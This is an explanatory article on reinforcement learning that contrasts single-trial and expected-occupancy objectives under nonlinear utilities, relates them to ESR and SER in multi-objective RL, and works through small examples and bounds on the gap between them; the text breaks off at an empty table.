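# Single-trial and expected-occupancy objectives under nonlinear utility

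## What are the two objectives?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act well by trial and error. The designer usually states the goal as a reward, a number attached to each situation, and the agent tries to maximize the total. Some goals cannot be stated this way. For example, a robot mapping a building should spread its time over all the rooms, and no fixed reward per visit captures that, because the value of another minute in the kitchen depends on how the robot has spent its other minutes. For such goals, researchers replace the reward with a utility function of how the agent divides its time among the possible situations. They call this subject convex reinforcement learning, or the study of general-utility Markov decision processes.

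A designer who uses a nonlinear utility must choose between two objectives, a choice that does not arise with a reward. An agent that follows a fixed rule of behavior still divides its time differently from run to run, because the environment, and possibly the rule itself, involves chance. The expected-occupancy objective averages the division of time over all possible runs and applies the utility to that average. The single-trial objective applies the utility to each run separately and averages the results. The two objectives can assign different values to the same behavior, and they can rank two behaviors differently.

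### Episodes, policies and occupancy

The usual model of an agent and its surroundings is the Markov decision process. *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023) defines the finite version by a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, a horizon of T steps, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier, which is what "Markov" means. One run from a starting state to the end of the horizon is an episode, or trial.

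A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A Markovian policy depends only on the current state and the time step, and a stationary policy depends only on the current state. A history-dependent policy, which many papers call "non-Markovian", may also depend on anything that happened earlier in the episode. Any of these policies can be deterministic or randomized.

Occupancy is the share of time that the agent spends in each state. For one finished episode it is a simple count, written d_1:

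d_1(s) = (steps spent in state s) / T

For n finished episodes, pool the steps and count again:

d_n(s) = (steps spent in state s across all n episodes) / (nT)

Both are empirical occupancies, records of something that happened, and both depend on luck. The expected occupancy of a policy, d^pi, is the average of d_n over everything that could have happened:

d^pi(s) = E[d_n(s)]

This average is the same for every n, so d^pi depends only on the policy and its environment. d^pi may not resemble any episode the agent could experience, and most of what follows depends on that fact.

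Ordinary reinforcement learning can ignore the distinction. Suppose the agent collects r(s) for each step in state s. Adding up rewards step by step gives the same total as multiplying each state's reward by the number of steps spent there, so the return of an episode is T times the sum of r(s)d_1(s). Average over episodes and the expected return becomes

expected return = T × Σ_s r(s) d^pi(s)

The sum is an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. Expected return is therefore linear in expected occupancy, and the constant T doesn't affect which policy is best.

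The same holds when the horizon is infinite and later steps are discounted. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning under uncertain transition probabilities, describes the discounted occupancy as a count of the time spent at each state-action pair, with later visits weighted less. The return is again linear in this occupancy. The occupancies an agent can achieve form a convex region with flat faces, whose corners correspond to stationary policies that never randomize. A linear function on such a region always reaches its maximum at a corner, so an agent with an ordinary reward never needs to randomize.

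### Goals that are not linear

Exploration is the standard example of a goal outside this scheme. If the agent is to visit all states as evenly as possible, a natural utility is the entropy of its occupancy,

F(d) = −Σ_s d(s) ln d(s)

which is 0 when the agent spends all its time in one state and reaches its maximum when the shares are equal. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. No assignment of rewards to states can reproduce this function. Take two states: all the time in the first scores 0, all the time in the second scores 0, and an even split scores ln 2, about 0.693. A linear function that is 0 at both ends would be 0 in the middle too.

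Another goal is imitation, where the designer takes a target occupancy d_E from an expert's demonstrations and wants the agent's occupancy to be close to it. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, measure the squared distance between the two. Others use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The negative of either is a utility to maximize. Santos and colleagues also list goals that combine several running totals, such as speed and fuel, through a nonlinear function. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, researchers call the two ways of averaging in this case scalarized expected returns and expected scalarized returns.

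Utilities here are concave unless stated otherwise. A function is concave when its value at a weighted average of two points is never less than the same weighted average of its values at those points. Entropy and the negative squared distance to an expert are both concave. Much of the literature instead minimizes a convex function, which is the same problem with the sign flipped, and the name "convex reinforcement learning" covers both.

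### Averaging first or scoring first

With F and the occupancies in hand, the objectives take one line each:

J_inf = F(d^pi)

J_1 = E[F(d_1)]

J_n = E[F(d_n)]

J_inf is the expected-occupancy objective. Mutti and colleagues call it the infinite-trials objective because the pooled occupancy of n independent episodes converges to d^pi only as n goes to infinity. J_1 is the single-trial objective. J_n, the n-trial objective, lies between them. It is computed by pooling the steps of n episodes into one distribution, applying the utility once to that distribution, and averaging the result over all possible outcomes of the n episodes.

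J_n is easy to misread. A researcher who runs a thousand episodes, computes the entropy of each and reports the mean has estimated J_1 with good precision. To estimate J_inf from the same data, the researcher would pool the thousand records and compute a single entropy. The two procedures differ only in whether they combine the episodes before or after computing entropy.

Santos and colleagues treat an episode's occupancy as a random vector, so each episode has its own utility and a policy produces a distribution of utilities. J_1 is the mean of that distribution. J_inf is not, in general, a statistic of the distribution, and it can take a value that no single episode reaches.

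For linear F the order does not matter. If F(d) = Σ r(s)d(s), then the expectation passes through the sum and

J_n = E[Σ r(s) d_n(s)] = Σ r(s) E[d_n(s)] = Σ r(s) d^pi(s) = J_inf

for every n. Someone who wants a good result in one real episode can therefore plan with averages and lose nothing, and ordinary reinforcement learning does exactly that.

For concave F the link is Jensen's inequality, which extends the definition of concavity from a blend of two points to an average over any number of them: the value of F at the average is at least the average of the values of F. Put the random occupancy d_n into the inequality and recall that its average is d^pi:

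J_inf = F(d^pi) = F(E[d_n]) ≥ E[F(d_n)] = J_n

So J_inf is never below J_n. A policy's Jensen gap is the difference J_inf − J_n. The inequality reverses when the objective is a convex cost to be minimized, as in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025), but the expected-occupancy objective still gives the more favorable figure.

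Mutti and colleagues write that the inequality is strict, and the gap therefore positive, whenever F is strictly concave and n is finite. This also requires the occupancy to vary from one set of episodes to another. If a policy produces the same occupancy every time, then d_n equals d^pi with certainty and the gap is zero however curved F is. Curvature and variation are both necessary, and the first example below has a strongly curved F but a policy whose occupancy does not vary.

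### Three rooms

An agent lives in a center room C, with a room L on its left and a room R on its right. An episode records four steps. The agent starts in C, and a fair coin flip sends it to L or R. It then returns to C and chooses L or R. The utility is the entropy of the agent's occupancy, which is listed in the order C, L, R.

Under the first policy, the agent goes to the side room it has not yet seen. If chance picked L, the agent picks R, and vice versa. Every episode then has two steps in C and one in each side room, which gives an occupancy of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) with entropy 1.040 nats. Because the occupancy is the same in every episode, J_1 and J_inf are both 1.040.

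Now if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose its last move, half the time it goes to the unseen room and the episode scores 1.040 as before. The other half of the time it returns to the room it has already visited, so the occupancy is (1/2, 1/2, 0) or (1/2, 0, 1/2) and the entropy is only 0.693. The single-trial objective is the mean of the two scores, 0.866. But the two lopsided occupancies are equally likely and average to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), so the expected occupancy is again (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and J_inf is 1.040.

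A policy that always returns to the room it has just seen misses a room in every episode and scores 0.693 each time, the lowest possible score. Its expected occupancy is still (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), because the missed room is chosen uniformly at random, and its J_inf is still 1.040. Agents that always explore, explore half the time or never explore are therefore all optimal under J_inf, and an algorithm that maximizes it could return any of them.

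Under an ordinary reward, the two agents do equally well on average. If the reward is 1 for each step in L and 0 elsewhere, the agent that seeks the unseen room receives exactly 1 in every episode. The coin-tosser receives 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which also averages to 1. The expected total depends only on how often the agent visits L on average, and expected occupancy retains that information. Entropy also depends on which visits occur together in the same episode, and averaging the occupancies before computing entropy loses that information.

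The best single-trial policy here has to remember which side room was picked at random, whereas a policy never needs such memory under an ordinary reward.

### Two doors

In the second example, the agent stands in front of two doors, A and B. It goes through one and stays behind it for the rest of the episode. States that the agent cannot leave are called absorbing. The utility is the entropy of how the agent's time is split between A and B, ignoring the starting position.

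Each episode is spent entirely behind one door, so its entropy is 0, and the single-trial objective J_1 is 0 for every policy. The expected-occupancy objective J_inf depends on the policy. An agent that always picks A has expected occupancy (1, 0) and J_inf = 0. An agent that tosses a fair coin has expected occupancy (1/2, 1/2) and J_inf = ln 2, or 0.693, even though none of its episodes divides time between the doors.

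The fair coin is also the unique best policy under J_inf. The achievable occupancies form a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), with the two deterministic policies at the ends, and entropy is highest at the midpoint. Mutti and colleagues note that a Markovian policy is always enough to maximize J_inf, but it may have to randomize.

The simplest case of pooling uses two episodes. If the coin-tosser goes through different doors, the pooled occupancy is even and scores 0.693. If it goes through the same door twice, the pooled occupancy scores 0. Each outcome has probability 1/2, so J_2 is the average, 0.347, which is halfway between J_1 and J_inf.

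The same difference can arise with utilities other than entropy. Santos and colleagues use the same layout, a start state and two absorbing states, to prove that the objectives can differ over an infinite horizon. They score an occupancy by the sum of its squared shares, which the agent tries to minimize. This is equivalent to maximizing the utility F(d) = −Σ d(s)². If the agent picks A with probability p and F is applied to the long-run shares of time, each episode scores −1 and the expected occupancy scores −(p² + (1−p)²). When p = 1/2, these scores are −1 and −1/2.

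So far, the two objectives have differed only where one of them ranked the policies equally. Adding a third door to the example makes them rank two policies in opposite orders. Behind this door, a shuttle carries the agent back and forth so that it spends four fifths of every episode in room A and one fifth in room B. An agent that always takes the shuttle has an occupancy of (4/5, 1/5) in every episode, so both objectives give it 0.500. The coin-tosser gets 0 under the single-trial objective and 0.693 under the expected-occupancy objective, so the shuttle policy ranks higher under the first and lower under the second. No policy maximizes both, because J_inf reaches its maximum only if the agent spends equal time in the two rooms on average. That requires skipping the shuttle in some episodes, which then score 0 under the single-trial objective.

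| Example and policy | Expected occupancy | J_1 | J_inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms, go to the unseen room | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 1.040 | 1.040 |
| Three rooms, toss a fair coin | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 0.866 | 1.040 |
| Three rooms, go back to the same room | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 0.693 | 1.040 |
| Two doors, always A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Two doors, toss a fair coin | (1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 0.693 |
| Third door added, always take the shuttle | (4/5, 1/5) | 0.500 | 0.500 |

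### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction is older than convex reinforcement learning. Santos and colleagues trace it to chapter 7 of *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes*, a 1970 book by the operations researcher Cyrus Derman. Derman observed that minimizing a function of the frequencies an agent realizes differs from minimizing a function of the expected frequencies. By their account, he gave no concrete example and did not work out what the difference depends on.

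In operations research, *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies* (Altman and Shwartz, 1991) later distinguished expected state-action frequencies from sample-path frequencies, which are observed along a single run. Its main problems concern average costs, which under suitable conditions are linear in the expected frequencies, so the choice between the two did not affect the value of a policy.

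The choice of objective does matter once a designer imposes constraints. Moshe Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) considers an agent with a constraint on its frequencies, in an environment with separate regions that it cannot leave once it enters. If the constraint applies to expected frequencies, the only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the remainder of an optimal plan should itself be optimal from wherever the agent has arrived. Applying the constraint to each sample path avoids this problem. Mutti and colleagues list linearly constrained problems among those where the single-trial and expected-occupancy versions agree. Their proof is sound for constraints that the agent must meet on average, but it does not cover constraints that the agent must meet in every episode.

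Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005), in *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies*, give an example similar to the two doors. An agent chooses at each step which of two states comes next, and the target is to spend half the time in each while almost never switching. If a fair draw picks the starting state and the agent then stays there, the expected frequencies match the target exactly, but in any given run the agent spends all its time in one state. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that no stationary policy brings the realized frequencies to the target with certainty, but a policy that changes over time can. Under this policy, the agent stays for one step, then switches and stays for two, then three, and so on, so that switches become rarer and the share of time in each state approaches half. Because this agent can go back, unlike the agent behind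 a door, it can achieve in a single long run what the coin-tosser achieves only across many runs.

Early work on convex reinforcement learning did not make this distinction. Hazan and colleagues (2019) posed the field's founding problem, maximizing the entropy of the expected state distribution, and the papers that generalized it to other utilities still applied the utility to the expected distribution. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this implicitly assumes infinitely many trials, and they proposed finite-trial objectives as an alternative. Their leading example is an investor who can test a trading strategy in any number of simulated markets but will deploy it in only one real market, and so has no use for the average occupancy over markets that never happened. They make the same case for self-driving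 cars and medical treatment, and they bound how much an agent can lose by optimizing J_inf when the true objective is J_n.

Expected occupancy is still the common starting point. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines occupancy through the probability of being in each state and taking each action at each time step, then applies the utility to that occupancy. Its objective is therefore a discounted form of J_inf.

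## Is it the same split in multi-objective reinforcement learning?

Multi-objective reinforcement learning deals with agents that have several aims at once. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operator wants to produce energy, supply farmers with water and avoid floods. Engineers usually combine such aims into one reward by trial and error. They set a penalty for floods, train the agent, look at what it does and adjust the penalty. Hayes and colleagues object that this leaves the trade-off to the engineers, and that some preferences cannot be expressed as a single additive reward.

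The alternative is to keep the aims apart for as long as possible. At each step the agent receives a vector of rewards, with one number for each objective, and the vectors add up over the episode to a return vector R. A utility function u then turns a return vector into a single number. If u is nonlinear, the designer again has to decide whether to average first or to score first:

SER = u(E[R])

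ESR = E[u(R)]

Scalarized expected returns (SER) average the return vectors over all possible episodes and apply the utility to the average. Expected scalarized returns (ESR) apply the utility to each episode's return vector and average the scores. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, defines both formally and notes that they coincide when u is linear. (A designer could also apply u to the reward vector at every step, a third option that *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) calls returns of scalarised rewards.)

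### Translating in both directions

SER and ESR are J_inf and J_1 in other notation. To see this, let r(s) be the vector of rewards that the agent collects for one step in state s. As with a single reward, the return depends only on the shares of time:

R = T × Σ_s r(s) d_1(s)

An episode's return vector is therefore a linear image of its occupancy. Taking expectations on both sides gives E[R] = T × Σ_s r(s) d^pi(s). Now define a utility on occupancies by

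F(d) = u(T × Σ_s r(s) d(s))

With this F, the two criteria become

ESR = E[u(R)] = E[F(d_1)] = J_1

SER = u(E[R]) = F(d^pi) = J_inf

If u is concave, then F is too, because the expression inside u is linear in d. Jensen's inequality then applies as before, so SER is never below ESR. Averaging the return vectors of n episodes before applying u gives J_n in the same way.

The proof assumes that the state fixes the reward. If the reward also depends on the action, the same argument works with shares of time for state-action pairs. Random rewards require a further change for ESR but not for SER. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return* (Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2018) describes an agent that gathers fish at a river and wood in a forest, where each attempt to catch a fish succeeds with probability 0.1. The agent's occupancy records how long it spent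 fishing but not how many fish it caught. That is enough for SER, because only the average catch matters, and that is 0.1 fish per attempt. ESR depends on the actual catch, so the translation works only after the modeler adds the outcome of each attempt to the state.

Conversely, exploration, imitation and every other goal from convex reinforcement learning can be written as a multi-objective problem with one objective per state. Each state has its own reward component, so a step in the third state, for example, earns 1 in the third component and 0 in the others. The return vector then counts the visits to each state, so R = T × d_1. For any function F of occupancy, setting u(x) = F(x/T) gives ESR = E[F(d_1)] and SER = F(d^pi). In the three-room example, the agent that seeks the unseen room has the return vector (2, 1, 1) in every episode, while the coin-tosser gets (2, 1, 1) half the time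 and otherwise (2, 2, 0) or (2, 0, 2).

### Three actions

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which SER, ESR and a weighted sum each lead to different behavior. An episode has two steps. The first brings no reward, and at the second the agent picks one of three actions, with return vectors (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). The utility is log R_1 + log R_2, which favors balance because an extra unit adds more utility in the objective with the lower return.

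ESR scores each action separately, giving utilities of log 9, log 16 and log 9, so the balanced action is best. Randomizing cannot help, since the ESR of a randomized policy is an average of these three utilities.

Under SER the probabilities have to be chosen together. If the agent picks the actions with probabilities p_1, p_2 and p_3, its average return vector is

(9p_1 + 4p_2 + p_3, p_1 + 4p_2 + 9p_3)

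and its utility is the logarithm of the product of the two entries. The entries add up to 10 − 2p_2. For a given sum, a product is largest when its two factors are equal, so the best policy never takes the balanced action and tosses a fair coin between the extremes. Its average return vector is (5, 5) and its SER is log 25, against log 16 for the balanced action. No episode ever returns (5, 5).

A weighted sum with weights w and 1 − w gives 1 + 8w to the first action, 9 − 8w to the third and 4 to the balanced one. The values for the first and third actions average 5, so at least one of them is always above 4, and no choice of weights makes the balanced action best.

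| Policy | Average return vector | ESR | SER |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | (9, 1) | log 9 | log 9 |
| Balanced action | (4, 4) | log 16 | log 16 |
| Third action | (1, 9) | log 9 | log 9 |
| Fair coin between first and third | (5, 5) | log 9 | log 25 |

This example has the same structure as the two doors with the shuttle added, and the balanced action corresponds to the shuttle. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in policies learned on a larger problem, where a taxi has 50 steps to serve two groups of passengers. The ESR policy served both groups in each episode, while the SER policy served one group in some episodes and the other group in the rest.

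They also change the three-action example so that the agent collects (2, 0) before it chooses. The return vectors become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), and the third action is now best under ESR, with a value of log 27 against log 24 for the previous best. So the right choice depends on what the agent has already collected. The agent does not yet need memory, because every episode of the altered problem starts with the same (2, 0).

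### Where the two fields differ

The mathematics is the same, but the typical problems differ in how many objectives they have. Most multi-objective work has a handful. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) counts four or more as "many" and cites a jet engine controller with eight. In the occupancy version, a robot that maps a building divided into a thousand cells has a thousand components to balance. An agent that must keep track of its past therefore stores a short list of running totals in a typical multi-objective problem, but a full table of visit counts in the occupancy version.

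Multi-objective researchers also use a wider range of utilities. Kim and colleagues observe that utilities under SER are typically concave, while ESR utilities need not be. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) works through a convex example, u(x) = x_1² + x_2². One lottery returns (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The other returns (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. The first lottery scores higher under SER, 18 to 12.02, and the second scores higher under ESR, 19.4 to 19. Jensen's inequality reverses direction when the utility is convex rather than concave, so ESR exceeds SER for both lotteries.

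For some utilities in common use the inequality has no fixed direction at all. The product u(x) = x_1 x_2 is neither concave nor convex, and for it

SER − ESR = E[R_1]E[R_2] − E[R_1 R_2] = −Cov(R_1, R_2)

SER is higher than ESR if the two returns tend to move in opposite directions from episode to episode, and lower if they tend to rise and fall together. Convex reinforcement learning results that rely on concavity do not apply to such a utility.

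Since log x_1 + log x_2 is the logarithm of x_1 x_2, the sum of logs and the product rank definite outcomes identically, and SER ranks policies the same way under either utility. ESR can rank them differently. Suppose the agent can have (4, 4) for certain or an even chance of (1, 1) and (6, 6). Under ESR, the gamble scores higher with the product, 18.5 to 16, but the certain outcome scores higher with the sum of logs, log 16 to log 6. SER only requires a utility that puts average return vectors in the right order, whereas ESR also depends on how far apart the outcomes' utilities are. The same holds for J_inf and J_1, respectively.

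Discounting is a smaller difference. Multi-objective papers often use infinite episodes and multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ < 1. The translation still holds if occupancy also weights a visit at step t by γ^t. The ESR of a discounted problem is then the single-trial objective for one episode's discounted occupancy.

### How the criteria got their names

The survey by Roijers and colleagues presented SER and ESR side by side, using numbers from an example it had adapted from White's *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982). White's example has one state and three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and the agent acts forever. No policy that always repeats one action Pareto-dominates another such policy, meaning that none is at least as good as another on every objective and better on at least one. But an agent that alternates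 between the first two actions, starting with the first, earns 3/(1 − γ²) on the first objective and 3γ/(1 − γ²) on the second. When γ is above 1/2, both exceed the 1/(1 − γ) that repeating the third action earns on each objective. The best policy may therefore have to change its action over time even though the state never changes.

Nothing in White's example is random, so SER and ESR agree about each of these policies. White was concerned with which value vectors a policy can achieve, and that also turned out to depend on memory. *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension* (2023) points out that White's vector version of the Bellman equations can yield vectors that no policy in White's class attains. Policies in that class ignore past states, and the proposed correction lets them use the past.

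The survey uses the same rewards but adds chance. The agent chooses once between two actions. The risky action leads, with equal probability, to a state that gives a reward of (3, 0) forever or to one that gives (0, 3) forever. The safe action leads to a state that gives (1, 1) forever. The utility is the product of the two returns. Under SER the risky action scores 2.25 times as much as the safe one. Under ESR it scores 0, because one of the two returns is 0 in every episode. White's agent can alternate between (3, 0) and (0, 3) within a single run, but here the agent cannot go back, so it achieves the mixture only across runs.

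Roijers and colleagues wrote that SER was standard in the literature and that they knew of no work on multi-objective decision processes that used ESR. Some of their survey's conclusions depend on SER. For instance, they noted that a designer can replace White's alternating policy with a mixture policy, which picks one of several simple policies at random at the start and then sticks to it. This works for average returns, but in discussing medical treatment they called mixture policies inappropriate, since one patient would get strong relief with severe side effects, the next would get neither, and only the average over patients would look good.

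Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé introduced the first learning method for ESR in 2018. In their fishing problem, the agent needs two pieces of wood to grill each fish, so its utility is the smaller of the number of fish and half the number of pieces of wood, rounded down. A mixture policy that gathers only fish in half the episodes and only wood in the other half does reasonably well under SER, but it never grills a fish and scores 0 under ESR. They suggest that the distinction stayed hidden because many researchers assumed that the correct solution was the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy Pareto-dominates. Researchers who start from that assumption don't have to ask how anyone will use the policy.

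Researchers in other fields had less trouble with the idea. Hayes and colleagues note that ESR is the more common criterion in multi-objective game theory. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) treats SER and ESR as special cases of a choice that arises for any measure of risk, including the expectation. Within reinforcement learning, the survey's warning came several years before Mutti and colleagues gave a similar one about convex objectives.

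### When the utility is unknown

Papers on convex reinforcement learning usually take F as given. Multi-objective researchers often assume that u is unknown during training, so they look for a set of policies that contains a good one for whatever u turns out to be. The survey's example is a public transport system that trades delays against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes from day to day. The planner computes the set once and picks a policy from it when the day's price is known.

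Under SER, the Pareto front contains a best policy for every utility that increases in each objective. Under ESR, it can leave out the best policy. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient whose utility is the product of a treatment's effectiveness and comfort. Plan A gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and plan B gives (0.45, 0.45) for certain. Plan A's average of (0.5, 0.5) Pareto-dominates plan B, so B is not on the front. But the patient will probably go through treatment only once, so ESR is the relevant criterion, and under it B is better, with an expected utility of 0.2025 compared with 0 for A.

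To avoid discarding plans like B, an algorithm has to compare whole distributions of return vectors. Hayes and colleagues do so with first-order stochastic dominance, a tool from economics. One policy ESR-dominates another if, for every vector v, its probability of returning at most v in every objective is no larger than the other's, and for at least one v it is smaller. They call the set of ESR-dominant policies the ESR set. Neither treatment plan dominates the other. The probability of returning at most (0.5, 0.5) is 1 for plan B and 0 for plan A, so B does not dominate A. The probability of returning at most (1, 0) is 0.5 for A and 0 for B, so A does not dominate B.

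Röpke and colleagues require that, for one policy to distributionally dominate another, it must also be strictly better in the distribution of at least one objective taken alone. The policies that no other policy distributionally dominates form the distributional undominated set. This set always contains the Pareto front, because a policy that distributionally dominates another also Pareto-dominates it on average. A smaller version, the convex distributional undominated set, also excludes policies dominated by a probabilistic mixture of others.

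Both papers prove that a dominated policy has lower expected utility, but only under a condition on u. The condition, which they state for two objectives, is that the cross-derivative ∂²u/∂x_1∂x_2 is not positive, meaning that having more of one objective does not make the other more valuable. The sum of logs satisfies this condition because its cross-derivative is 0, but the product, which is the utility in the treatment example, does not.

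The condition matters, as a small example shows. Let policy X return (5, 1) or (1, 5) with equal probability, and let policy Y return (1, 1) or (4, 4) with equal probability. X dominates Y under both definitions, so both methods discard Y. But if utility is the product of the two returns, X has an expected utility of 5 and Y has 8.5. This example contradicts Rodriguez-Soto's summary of the result of Röpke and colleagues, which says it holds for every strictly increasing utility. For a user who wants both objectives to do well together, neither set is guaranteed to contain the best policy.

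The Pareto front and the distributional undominated set are also of little use for goals about occupancy. With one reward component per state, the components of every return vector add up to T, so a policy can gain on one component only by losing on another. No average return vector therefore Pareto-dominates a different one, and both sets contain every policy. The designer has to specify some properties of F to narrow the choice.

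## How large is the difference, and does it fade with more or longer episodes?

Suppose a designer plans with J_inf, but what counts in the end is the result of n episodes. Let π* be a policy that maximizes J_inf and π† a policy that maximizes J_n. By deploying π* the designer loses J_n(π†) − J_n(π*). For concave F, this loss is at most the Jensen gap of π* itself:

J_n(π†) ≤ J_inf(π†), by Jensen's inequality

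J_inf(π†) ≤ J_inf(π*), because π* maximizes J_inf

J_n(π†) − J_n(π*) ≤ J_inf(π*) − J_n(π*), by combining the two and subtracting J_n(π*)

The right-hand side involves only the policy the designer already has, so the designer can simulate that policy to estimate its gap without first finding π†, which can be much harder. The gap limits how much any other policy could improve on the current one.

The loss can equal the gap or be much smaller. In the three-room example, the coin-tosser's gap and loss are both 0.173 at n = 1, because the agent that seeks the unseen room scores 1.040 in every episode. In the two-door example, the coin-tosser's gap is 0.693 but its loss is 0, since every policy scores 0 in a single episode, though the loss is 0.500 once the shuttle is available.

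### More episodes

If F is L-Lipschitz, the gap is at most L times the expected distance between d_n and d^pi. L-Lipschitz means that the values of F at any two occupancies differ by at most L times the distance between them, where distance is the sum over states of the absolute differences in shares.

That distance is easy to bound if the episodes are independent. The share d_1(s) lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most its mean, d^pi(s). Averaging n independent episodes divides the variance by n. An expected absolute deviation never exceeds the standard deviation, so

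E|d_n(s) − d^pi(s)| ≤ √(d^pi(s)/n)

The sum of the right-hand sides over S states is largest when all the shares equal 1/S, and it then comes to √(S/n). Therefore

J_inf − J_n ≤ L√(S/n)

Halving this bound takes four times as many episodes. Two occupancies are never more than 2 apart, so the gap can't exceed 2L for any n, and the bound is tighter than that only when n is greater than S/4. For a robot that maps a building of a thousand cells, that means more than 250 episodes.

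Mutti and colleagues give a larger bound in their 2023 paper. They state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

4LT√(2S ln(4T/δ)/n)

Neither the confidence level δ nor the factor T in front is necessary. The loss is a difference between two expectations, so for a given problem it is a fixed number, not a random one. The factor T comes from a slip in the proof. Mutti and colleagues compare realized and expected state distributions at each of T time steps for two policies, making 2T comparisons. They then use a union bound, which adds up the probabilities that the individual comparisons fail. This correctly puts 2T inside the logarithm, but in the last step they also multiply the size of the deviation by 2T.

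Santos and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on the number of trials, apply the same technique to discounted episodes cut off after H steps, and there the length appears only inside the logarithm. With A actions and discount factor γ, they show that the utility of n realized episodes lies within

L(√(2SA ln(2H/δ)/n) + 2γ^H)

of J_inf with probability at least 1 − δ. A confidence level makes sense here because the realized utility does vary. The term 2γ^H covers the part of the run that the cutoff removes. Santos and colleagues point out that their bound grows without limit as H increases. That growth comes from the method of proof, since the variance argument above never divides an episode into steps and gives L√(SA/n) for the expected gap at any length.

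Because of the extra factors, the bound of Mutti and colleagues drops below the trivial bound of 2L only after about 5,300 episodes with three states, six steps and δ = 0.05. They argue that their bound is not vacuous in relevant applications and cite their experiments. Those experiments show real losses, but they use a single episode, for which the bound is far above any possible loss.

The 1/√n rate itself is correct for some utilities. In the two-door example, let the utility be minus the distance between the agent's occupancy and an even split. The coin-tosser's expected occupancy is even, so J_inf = 0. Its gap is 1 for one episode, 0.5 for two and about 0.8/√n for many, which is still 0.08 at n = 100. The gap shrinks slowly because this utility has a sharp peak at the expected occupancy, so even a small deviation lowers utility in proportion to its size.

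*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) includes a task where the agent minimizes the largest of several linear costs. This function has a kink wherever two costs tie for largest, and minimizing it often leads to such a tie.

### Smooth utilities

Without a kink, the gap shrinks faster, at the rate 1/n. In the Taylor expansion of F around d^pi, the first-order term is linear in d_n − d^pi, so it averages to zero because d^pi is the mean of d_n. The leading remaining term is half the curvature times the squared deviation. The expected squared deviation is the variance of d_n, which falls as 1/n.

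To make this precise, let V be the sum over states of the variance of d_1(s), and suppose that the downward curvature of F is at least c and at most M in every direction. Then

cV/(2n) ≤ J_inf − J_n ≤ MV/(2n)

Santos and colleagues prove the lower bound for endless discounted episodes, where V is the summed variance of the discounted shares of state-action pairs. Their proof uses only the curvature and the independence of the episodes, so it also works for finite episodes. They show that c can be 1 for entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a quadratic cost defined by a matrix, c can be twice the matrix's smallest eigenvalue. The upper bound doesn't grow with the number of states, because V is always below 1.

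For the utility F(d) = −Σ d(s)², c and M are both 2, so the gap is exactly V/n. The 1/n lower bound is therefore compatible with the 1/√n upper bounds in the two papers, and it has the right rate for smooth utilities.

Entropy needs separate treatment because its curvature in the direction of state s is 1/d(s), which has no upper limit as the share approaches zero. Its slope is unbounded there as well, so neither L nor M exists. However, a direct calculation shows that the entropy gap equals the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of d_n from d^pi. A standard inequality between that divergence and the variance then gives

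J_inf − J_n ≤ ln(1 + (1/n) Σ_s Var[d_1(s)]/d^pi(s)) ≤ ln(1 + (S−1)/n)

where the sum runs over states with d^pi(s) > 0. At n = 1 the last expression is ln S, and an agent that picks one of S doors uniformly at random and stays behind it has exactly this gap.

Statisticians face the same problem when they estimate the entropy of a distribution from n independent draws, because the entropy of the sample is too low on average. Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* that this estimate is reliable in the worst case only when n is much larger than the number of possible values. An episode spent entirely behind one door counts as one draw, while an episode in which the agent moves around usually counts as more than one.

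The Miller–Madow correction, a common remedy for the downward bias of sample entropy, adds (S−1)/(2m) to the entropy of a sample of m draws from S possible values (*Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions*, 2014). It predicts the gap for the three-room coin-tosser. Each episode contains two independent fair choices between the side rooms, so n episodes provide 2n draws from two values, and the correction is 1/(4n). The agent spends only half its time in the side rooms, which halves the effect to 1/(8n).

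The coin-tosser's exact gap lies between the two bounds. Here V = 1/16, so the lower bound is 1/(32n), and the variance form of the upper bound is ln(1 + 1/(4n)).

| Episodes pooled | Lower bound | Exact gap | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
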